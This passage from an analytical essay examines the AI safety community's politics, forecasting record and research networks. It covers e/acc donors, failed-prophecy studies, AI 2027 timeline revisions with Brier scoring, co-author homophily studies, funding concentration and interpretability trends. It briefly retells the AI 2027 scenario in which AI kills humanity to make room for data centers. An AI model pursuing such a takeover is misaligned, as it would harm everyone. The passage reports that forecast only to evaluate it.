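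Some of the donors have ties to the movement. Andreessen adopted its label, and Lonsdale, an investor who also gave to Leading the Future, interviewed Verdon and called e/acc an antidote to dystopian stories about technology. But the network copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto super PACs spent about $170 million on the same elections. They didn't need e/acc's ideas about entropy to do so, which suggests that financial interest is enough to explain this kind of spending.

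The donors' accelerationist beliefs and their commercial interests also diverge over state AI laws. The *Notes* praise a system of small states with different rules, which would compete for members and capital until the best arrangements won. American states that pass different AI laws are a modest version of this, yet Leading the Future wants Congress to override them. Uniform rules are cheaper for companies that sell in all fifty states, and the donors chose the policy that suits those companies over the experimentation that accelerationists favor. An accelerationist could answer that state laws reduce variety among companies.

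White complains more broadly that Silicon Valley's philosophies always seem to favor their adherents' getting rich. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the adherents are insincere, since people often come to believe what benefits them financially. The same suspicion applies to the other side, since Anthropic's support for regulation could also serve its business if smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

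### What this could do to research

If e/acc distorts research priorities, it probably does so by making findings about risk easy to dismiss. Transformer reports that Andreessen has called efforts to communicate AI risks "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money", a description that would also fit Build American AI. Suspicion of the laboratories is common too. A skeptic can dismiss a laboratory's warning by saying that it wants rules to keep out competitors, and a nonprofit's warning about the same danger by saying that its donors are doomers. Each suspicion is sometimes justified, but someone who holds both by default is in an echo chamber.

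Investors could have a more direct effect. A founder who hopes to raise money from a firm whose partners despise "decels" has a reason not to publish a study of what might go wrong with the product, whether or not the founder believes in e/acc. Partners who cared only about returns would create the same pressure, but the movement may add to it by making caution look disloyal as well as bad for business.

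Political money could also discourage legislators from asking for such studies. A Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* described Leading the Future's goal as "to quash a philosophical debate" about whether AI could overpower humanity. The election results suggest the debate has continued.

All of this is inference, since no researcher has described dropping a study because of e/acc. Former employees of the laboratories, by contrast, have described papers that reviewers held back and projects that colleagues avoided.

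### One family or two?

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that accelerationists and safety advocates belong to the same quasi-religious family. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older movements whose followers hope to remake human beings through technology, create superhuman minds and settle space. Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle partly to eugenics, noting that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist.

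In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres points to promises of immortality, a paradise without suffering and even resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen. The acronym TESCREAL has no letter for e/acc, but Torres includes the movement and calls its quarrel with effective altruism a family dispute. There is decent evidence for the resemblance, since both Verdon and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, want civilization to spread through space and consider stagnation a serious danger. Verdon said that the two movements "align on quite a few things".

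In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the two sides share premises, including that human minds are not unique and that AI will strongly shape the future. Republicans and Democrats also share premises about voting and free speech, which a medieval peasant would notice before their disagreements. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL idea "highly polemical" and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replies that the idea is new and that more people are using it.

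The thesis holds up fairly well as a history of the ideas' origins, and the veteran of the old mailing lists who now calls himself an e/acc is a small example. It is much less useful for predicting what anyone will do. In Truthdig, Torres places accelerationism and effective altruism an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies, with AI ethics about three feet away. That map compares people's hopes for the distant future. On a map of views about what governments should do about AI now, Andreessen and Yudkowsky would be at opposite ends, and Torres, who according to Brennan supports a moratorium on AI research, would be close to Yudkowsky.

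## Dated predictions: failed prophecy and AI forecasts

People who call AI safety advocates an "apocalypse cult", as Andreessen did, usually assume that when the predicted date passes uneventfully, such groups explain away the failure and preach harder than before. That assumption comes mostly from one book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

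### The flood that did not come

The book is about Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and flying saucers would collect the believers the day before. Her main followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health center, and his wife Lillian. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe, and some were in Martin's house when no saucer came.

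According to the book, the group had shown little interest in recruits until then. Early on the 21st, Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. In their account, people who have given up a great deal for a belief cannot easily drop it. They try to persuade others instead, because each convert makes the belief seem more likely to be true. The psychologists suggested that dissonance might also explain the zeal of the early Christians.

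Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, went through Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box of the observers' notes, and concluded that every major claim in the book is false. The group was recruiting long before the predicted date. In April 1954 Martin was already recording messages telling her to spread the news. A magazine printed Charles Laughead's warning that September, although the book says apparently no one who received it published it. The observers' notes describe members working hard to recruit five teenage boys, who heard that they would be among only 144,000 people saved. The psychologists also classified similar events differently. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her cemetery lots, which the book treats as part of a period of little recruiting. On December 18, after a first missed pickup,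 she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, which the book presents as vigorous recruiting.

Afterwards the group broke up. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting or leadership. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had never really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later taught under the name Sister Thedra, and none of the 24 volumes of her teachings defends the prediction.

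The psychologists had also helped produce the events they reported. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was the favorite son of God. When the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and, at Riecken's request, made an emotional speech about faith. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin brightened and wrote the message about the canceled flood. Another observer faked messages from space. She and a colleague also helped stop a university psychologist's inquiry into the welfare of the Laugheads' children.

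Kelly's evidence on recruiting and manipulation is very strong because most of it comes from the researchers themselves. His evidence about belief is weaker. He found no record that the Laugheads ever recanted, and infers that they gave up the prophecy from the fact that they didn't promote it in magazines whose readers would have welcomed it. They and Martin also kept believing in messages from space. In a forum discussion of *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, one reader joked that Kelly's critique partly undermines itself, since Festinger's team responded to a failed prediction by bending the evidence and winning converts to their theory. The reader is partly right. Kelly shows that the famous example was false, but that doesn't rule out people sometimes behaving this way.

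### Do groups survive a failed date?

Sociologists later found a cleaner test in Montana. *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) describes a small Baha'i sect whose leader, the chiropractor Leland Jensen, had announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to enter fallout shelters. The sect met all five conditions that Festinger's team had listed for their effect. Members believed sincerely and acted on their belief, some by moving almost 2,000 miles or going into debt. The prediction was exact, it plainly failed, and the believers had one another for support.

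Jensen's followers lost conviction and recruited less. About two and a half hours after the deadline, people from one shelter went out to dinner and nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen set a new date of May 7, when the researchers joined them in the shelters again. Some members took months to admit how badly the failure had shaken them, so interviews that week would probably have overstated their faith. In an earlier case that Balch and colleagues describe, 103 members of a church stayed underground for 42 days waiting for a nuclear attack. They still believed when they came out, but they didn't try to recruit anyone.

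J. Gordon Melton, a scholar of American religion, also thought that the 1956 finding had failed to replicate, but he held that groups usually survive. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), he argues that outsiders focus on the prediction because it is the only part of the group they care about. Members also have a worldview, rituals and friends, and they rarely conclude that the prophecy failed, deciding instead that it came true invisibly. A network of mediums called the Universal Link expected a spectacular atomic event by Christmas morning 1967, and a year later a leading member described a great release of cosmic energy. Joanna Southcott, an English prophet, announced in 1814 that she would bear a divine son at 64. After she died childless, a disciple taught that the boy had gone straight from the womb to heaven.

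Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, answers that scholars have mostly studied groups that lasted long enough to be studied, and that even in the published cases the most common outcome is that the group ends. Kelly reports that of the five groups Melton cited as survivors, two broke up at once, one lost many members, and the fate of another cannot be verified. The sociologist Lorne Dawson later listed a Canadian group as a survivor in a review, although his source described the group as defunct. Kelly also found that groups that take their dates from an accepted authority such as the Bible do better than those that rely on a leader's private revelations.

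Kelly and Melton disagree partly about what has to survive. Within two years of the failure, Martin had dropped the date and told a newspaper that nobody could know the hour. But she was still warning of fires and floods in 1985, in a message that opens Melton's article. Kelly can therefore say that the prophecy did not survive, and Melton can say that the faith did. For an outsider judging a community's predictions, the loss of the date matters more than the survival of the group, because a prediction without a date can never fail.

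### What is left of evaporative cooling

In his 2007 essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", Yudkowsky started from the belief that groups often come back stronger after a failed prophecy, and offered a simpler explanation than cognitive dissonance. When the fastest molecules escape from a hot liquid, the rest are slower on average and the liquid cools. Similarly, when a prophecy fails, the members with the most doubts leave first. Those who stay are more convinced on average and no longer hear the doubters' objections, so they can become more extreme.

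Suppose five members of a group are 90% sure of its teaching and five are 50% sure, for an average of 70%. A failed prophecy lowers everyone's confidence by ten points, and the five who are now at 40% leave. The remaining five average 80%. An observer would see the group's average confidence rise by ten points, although every member had become less sure.

Kelly's criticism doesn't affect that arithmetic, which doesn't depend on Martin's group. But Martin's group was the best-known example of the comeback that Yudkowsky wanted to explain, and it never happened. The doubters did leave first. One new follower went for a drink with her boyfriend after an early missed pickup and never returned. Then the others left too. Evaporative cooling can only happen if the group continues after its doubters leave, and nobody knows how often groups do so after a failed date. It may better describe slow departures,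 such as the resignations from AI laboratories. A rising average also isn't evidence that the remaining members then push one another further. To test that, a researcher would have to follow the same people over time.

### *AI 2027*

Two AI forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have made that possible by publishing years of their own predictions. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and Lifland is his colleague. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the next few years might go. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario has two endings, one of them fairly hopeful. In the other, as retold in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline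 for its possible destruction of humanity*, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the AI 2027 team had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, but readers can't check a vague one. The year in the title was also easy to misread. It was the single most likely year, not the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. Someone might give 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, with the rest later or never. Their most likely year would be 2027, but their median would be 2029.

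The table shows the date by which each of them thought there was an even chance of having AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. The dates come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), except for the last row, which applies the shift of about a year and a half announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

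| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported the January 2026 dates as a doomsayer's retreat. Lifland and colleagues objected that the articles had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with new medians, though they admitted that they hadn't published their old medians prominently.

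Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their predicted date before it arrived, in both directions and for stated reasons, whereas Jensen moved his after the bombs had failed to fall. In 2025 they moved it later as they corrected their model and progress looked slower than in the scenario. In 2026 they moved it earlier because AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected. FutureSearch, a more conservative forecasting group, noted that the scenario's forecasters had moved towards its own position during 2025 and that Kokotajlo and Lifland then abruptly moved back.

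They also write unusually frankly about social influence in their notes. In 2021 Lifland discounted short forecasts because he thought people who held them were more likely to be drawn to AI safety. By mid-2024 his median had fallen to 2035, and he attributes the latest drop at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. The two men's medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart in April 2026. They work together and share a model, so their convergence is weak evidence that either is right. In August 2026, three methods of forecasting when AI would automate coding gave almost the same answer, which impressed Kokotajlo. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

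### The scenario against events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress in the scenario's first year, on the things they could measure, had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected AI to score 85% on a standard test of fixing real software by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the $18 billion they had predicted.

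By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90%. Part of that rise may come from the grading, because they had dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores they had got wrong. They also recorded a clear miss on China. In the scenario, the Chinese government had combined the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this.

The estimate then jumped. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated on November 10 that if METR is right, this part of the scenario is running five months ahead of schedule. They all now think that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers at some point in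 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%. They published quickly, warned of possible errors and used the same post to call for a pause, so the numbers should be checked carefully.

Most other forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. When Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure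 fantasy". Even the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or total economic output so far.

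Forecasts erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasts for that year sometimes overshot. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that checks such claims, judged this mostly false.

Still, a theory of failed prophecy does not cover people who predict a great change and then find it arriving early. These forecasters had to explain why they had underestimated a visible event, and neither the recruiting Festinger described nor Melton's idea of invisible fulfillment fits that situation. But events so far confirm only the scenario's claims about what AI can do. Faster progress in coding and mathematics makes its timetable more believable without showing that AI would want to kill anyone.

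### Have claims of apocalypse always been wrong?

Thelot's case against warnings of AI catastrophe rests partly on more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. After 200 failures and no successes, a simple rule for estimating probability puts the chance that the next prediction comes true at about one in 202, or 0.5%. The argument is a reasonable place to start, and it is a reminder to people who find a frightening theory convincing that many others once found theirs convincing too.

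The usual reply is that failed prophecy is the wrong reference class, or set of comparable past cases. A warning about AI is also a prediction about technology, and an expert warning that describes a mechanism. Epidemiologists who warned for years of a new pandemic also described a mechanism, and they were right. But it is easy to pick a class with a better record, and some of the obvious alternatives have poor records too. Past predictions about technology include the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's mistaken 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

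The claim has two parts. The prediction that AI will soon outperform experts belongs with other forecasts of AI progress, which were far too fast in Simon's day and have recently been too slow. The prediction that such AI would destroy humanity has no good reference class, since nobody has built anything like it before. Even someone who starts at one in 202 for the second part should end up at about 20% if what they learn about AI is 50 times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the evidence is anywhere near that strong, and counting failed prophecies can't resolve that disagreement.

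### Telling a forecast from a prophecy

A forecast needs more than a precise time. Jensen named the exact minute, but he gave no probability and staked all his teachings on being right. Companies can also be vague about probability. Anthropic predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, but in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research could not work out what probability the company attached to it. Only some of the company's statements sounded like more than 50%. Redwood, itself a safety research group, expected events to prove the prediction clearly false by the middle of 2027.

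A forecast also needs terms that both sides will interpret the same way when the date comes. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a skeptic's reply to the scenario, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Putting this in writing is admirable, but if METR's estimate holds up, the two sides could still disagree in 2028 about what "meaningfully" means. Kokotajlo and Lifland's recent forecasts have a similar weakness. It is fair for them to assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but unless they define a slowdown in advance, it could become as hard to establish that a forecast failed as it was with the prophecy of Southcott's child.

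People who bet on a forecast have to agree on how it will be judged. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* describes a bet with the researcher Jan Kulveit, who doubts that *AI 2027* will prove as accurate as an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. Kulveit will pay $800 if it does, as of April 2028, and receive $100 if it doesn't. He should accept those terms only if he is at least 89% sure that it won't. The two sides named a pool of possible judges in advance.

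Forecasters need to keep their old predictions public, because someone who could quietly replace each forecast just before its date would always seem to have been nearly right. Readers can prevent this by scoring every forecast, including the abandoned ones.

The usual measure is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a person who gave it 70% scores 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and a person who gave it 30% scores 0.09. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A prophet who is certain and wrong scores 1, the worst possible score.

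A single score says little about a forecaster's skill, because events correctly given a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten. If seven of ten such events happen, a forecaster who said 70% every time averages 0.21, while one who said 100% every time averages a worse 0.30. The scoring rule therefore rewards people for stating their real confidence, and forecasting tournaments apply it across many people and questions.

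It also penalizes excessive caution. One of the predictions checked in *2025 in AI predictions* gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so the prediction scores 0.36. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, a forecast that will score 0.86 if the solution of September 2026 stands. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in his group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November 2026 as much as METR's figures imply it did. If METR is right, that forecast scores at least 0.92.

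The next large test comes at the end of 2027. If AI that can do all white-collar work hasn't arrived by then, and nobody has slowed development, a forecaster who gave it a 65% chance will get a Brier score of 0.42, and one who gave it 35% will get 0.12 (lower is better). If it has arrived, the scores will be reversed.

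## The AI safety research field: shared funders, co-authors and topics

Eli Lifland noticed that spending time with people who expected AGI soon had probably moved his own forecast. Few researchers record such influences, so assessing how insular the AI safety field is requires other evidence, such as who writes papers together, who funds the work and which topics suddenly become popular.

### Who writes papers with whom

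The largest study of co-authors compares AI safety with AI ethics, whose researchers mostly study harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people AI is hurting now. Engineers on the safety side complain that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept every paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test, the keywords caught most of the relevant papers but also many unrelated ones, so Roytburg and Miller used a language model to check each remaining title and abstract and remove papers mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers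 by 20,690 authors. They classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the other 609 as mixed. They classified each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, homophily was 83.1%, meaning that 83.1% of ties between co-authors joined two people in the same group. There were 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, a split of 55% to 45%. If they chose co-authors at random, about 51% of ties (0.55² + 0.45²) would stay within a group and 49% would link the two groups. The actual share of ties between the groups was 17%, about a third of what random mixing would produce.

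The homophily figures depend on which ties the calculation includes. Homophily was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both because a tie between the groups counts once in the total but lowers both groups' own figures. The three percentages are consistent if, for every 100 ties between the groups, there were 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. These counts cover only two groups, although 2,328 of the repeat authors, or 51%, had a mixed record. The calculation must have left these people out or assigned each of them to one side.

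The calculation probably assigned some people who had worked on both subjects to each side of the reported divide. A pure author has written papers with safety keywords or ethics keywords, but never both. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because its keywords would count for both of them. If the calculation had covered only pure authors, homophily would have been 100%, and the reported figure was lower.

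The 51% baseline is also too low, because co-authors' labels depend partly on the papers they share. Suppose researchers choose the field of each paper by tossing a coin, and each writes three papers and is labeled by the majority. If two of them share one safety paper and write the rest separately, each has a 75% chance of writing at least one more safety paper. They therefore get the same label 62.5% of the time, even though neither has a preference about whom they work with. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the authors' labels and by rewiring the network, but neither check corrects for this.

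Their second network avoids the problem because it connects papers that share an author, and each paper gets its label from its own text. Homophily here was 71.2%, against about 50% for random mixing, so the divide is real but smaller. Safety papers hardly look insular by this measure, since only 46.5% of their ties led to other safety papers and the rest led to ethics papers.

### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

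Roytburg and Miller also found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and counted how many chains passed through the best-connected authors. The top 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. (The abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging between the two fields to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are for authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection is fragile and depends on a small elite.

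Shuffling the labels gives nearly the same numbers, 52.9% and 86.4%, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. A few very productive people connect everyone else in this network, as in many others.

The test of removing those people is more informative. The table shows how homophily changed as the best-connected authors dropped out.

| Authors removed | All ties | Safety authors' ties | Ethics authors' ties |
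|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 74.4% | 75.9% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| 300 | 90.5% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| 400 | 90.7% | 83.5% | 82.2% |

Removing the 200 busiest authors, about 4% of the total, would reduce the share of the network's ties that connect the fields from 17% to about 10%. A university or donor that wanted more contact between the fields could start by asking what makes careers like theirs possible.

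Another result weakens the case that safety and ethics researchers form two closed camps. Within five co-author links, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected, compared with only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. The safety-ethics figure was still below the 21.5% that shuffled labels would give.

### What conference papers leave out

The study covers only conference papers. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they haven't been peer reviewed and because many later appear at conferences, so they would be counted twice. The study also leaves out forum posts, although a good deal of AI safety research appears first, or only, on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer reports that authors can join the Alignment Forum only after earning the trust of existing members, and that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. The study therefore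 omits the part of the field most likely to be insular.

The study also includes many people who have little to do with this community. Its safety keywords include "testing", "explainability" and "AI robustness", which thousands of engineers write about for reasons unrelated to human extinction. It counts 9,634 pure safety authors, almost ten times the number of people who worked full time at dedicated AI safety organizations in 2025. The 83.1% figure therefore describes two branches of computer science better than it describes the circle of donors, forums and friends that critics usually have in mind.

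*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, many of them taken from the websites of 35 laboratories and other organizations, so the collection includes preprints. Researchers in both fields worried about models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, missing governance and malicious use. The abstracts also grew more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. If the convergence is real, the two fields increasingly study similar problems with different colleagues, which makes their separation more wasteful.

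Researchers' own accounts are similarly mixed. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics. Seventy-seven identified with more than one research area, but the 32 technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others. Most of the 93 probably came through a conference that exists to bring the two fields together, so the average researcher may well be less open than they are. One interviewee, a technical researcher, suspected some prejudice in AI safety against traditional academia, based on a belief that little good research had come from it. If the field merely overlooks academics, it is in a bubble and could fix this by inviting them, but an invitation will do less if its members have learned to expect nothing from academics.

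### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

In the ethnography "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how people come to hold the field's beliefs, which co-author counts can't show. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study extinction risks have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

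Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, lists four sites where Ahmed and colleagues observed this: online community building (through web forums and career advice), AI forecasting, AI safety research and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues claim that these sites reinforce one another. For example, a student who reads on a forum that AI may be the most important problem in the world could get career advice there too. Forecasts could then tell the student how soon the problem might need solving. Research papers turn the worry into technical problems that a programmer can work on, and prizes pay newcomers to try. The student might end up with a job in the field, among colleagues who entered it the same way and use the same vocabulary.

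People become cardiologists in much the same way. Medical students take advice from doctors, read what doctors publish and compete for prizes that doctors judge. Reputation works well when results keep testing it, as they do in medicine, where patients recover or die whatever cardiologists think of one another. Results test reputations less in AI safety, because the field's central predictions concern systems that don't exist yet. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, reports that Ahmed and colleagues also found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation.

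Ahmed and colleagues did not study a comparison group, so they can't say whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or any other young field. Their paper appeared in a sympathetic journal issue, which Hendrix (2024) describes in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The issue's editors argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish. Scholars who hold that view might be quick to see a closed ideology in AI safety. Still, Ahmed and colleagues' main observations are about practices that anyone can look up.

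### Donors, friends and grantees

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, which says Coefficient Giving is its main funder. That is roughly $110 million a year, a large sum for a field with about 1,000 full-time staff at its dedicated organizations, though some of it went to universities and individuals. Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding is unclear from this total, because other donors also give and the laboratories pay for much of the safety research themselves. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so a nonprofit that wants to stay independent of the laboratories often turns to donors with ties to effective altruism.

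The people overlap as well, and METR is a typical case. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier laboratories, and it has hired from Coefficient Giving, from another donor organization and from 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. When Transformer described these ties in late 2025, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's center for AI standards and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

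None of this shows wrongdoing, and Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts in good faith. To METR's credit, it published its report on the Hugging Face break-in even though the report was about a company where friends of its staff presumably work. Academics also marry one another and review one another's grants, but personal ties do more damage when applicants have nowhere else to apply.

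If five donors each have a 20% chance of liking an odd proposal and judge it separately, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one backer. If all five follow the same adviser, who also has a 20% chance of liking it, the chance falls to 20%. The field has five donors in both cases, so counting them doesn't show whether they judge independently. The idea can be abandoned without anyone suppressing it, because the researcher gets five refusals, concludes that the proposal was bad and works on something else.

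### What the FTX collapse tested

In 2022 the field nearly gained a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began giving large sums through his foundation's Future Fund to organizations and individuals concerned with the long-term future, including many in AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund dissolved. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

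Organizations dedicated to AI safety more than doubled their full-time staff by 2025 despite FTX's bankruptcy, which suggests that the field did not depend on FTX. The recovery was partly luck, because ChatGPT came out in the same month as the bankruptcy and made it much easier to raise money for AI safety. The field also came to rely more on its other big donor, Open Philanthropy, and nobody knows how it would do without that funding.

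The collapse of FTX was also a test of trust, and it showed how a loss affects a closely connected field. Donors, advisers and grantees had all relied on Bankman-Fried's reputation, and when it failed they were in trouble on the same day. A mistaken idea about AI could spread through the same connections and would take much longer to discover than a bankruptcy. The collapse doesn't prove that the effective altruism movement was unusually gullible, since professional investors with no connection to it also believed in Bankman-Fried.

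### The rush into mechanistic interpretability

Critics say this has already happened with at least two research topics. One is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace which parts of a model do what. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers can see every number but usually can't tell what any of them contributes. If interpretability researchers succeed, they might be able to tell whether a model that behaves well does so for the reasons its makers intended.

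Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided". Transformer quotes him attributing it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, the field chose a topic because influential people liked it. Hendrycks knows those people well, so he is well placed to judge, but he also runs an organization with its own research agenda.

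Academics who study language processing also complain that many of the newcomers don't engage with the usual academic venues and so keep reinventing existing methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this as a general danger when two communities work side by side without citing each other. Reinvention is good evidence of a bubble, because someone who had read the older papers would have no reason to repeat them. It is weaker evidence about whether the topic is worth studying, and a method that two groups discover separately may even be a good one.

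In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the incentives that had drawn academics, too, into the topic. Students need advisers, they wrote, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." This complicates Hendrycks's account, since professors who don't depend on Anthropic or its associates followed the students as well as the grants.

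In late 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was in effect giving up some of its own interpretability work. This gives some support to Hendrycks, because a well-equipped team would be unlikely to leave a topic that was going well. But it also counts against the idea that researchers in the field can't change their minds. DeepMind has its own money, so it can risk disappointing grantmakers. A small nonprofit with an interpretability grant would find it harder to make the same announcement.

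Defenders can answer that a partial retreat doesn't discredit the aim. No other method offers the prospect of revealing what a system is computing when its behavior doesn't show it, and a field should be willing to spend years on that even if early results disappoint. Roytburg and Miller, who are outside the circle that Hendrycks blames and had no outside funding, call these techniques powerful tools for the audits that AI ethics researchers want, and a few ethics papers have begun to use them. I find the charge that interpretability is a fashion convincing, but the charge that it is useless much less so. Donors probably sent too many researchers into interpretability too quickly, though some of those researchers would have gone anyway.

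### Scheming and the apes

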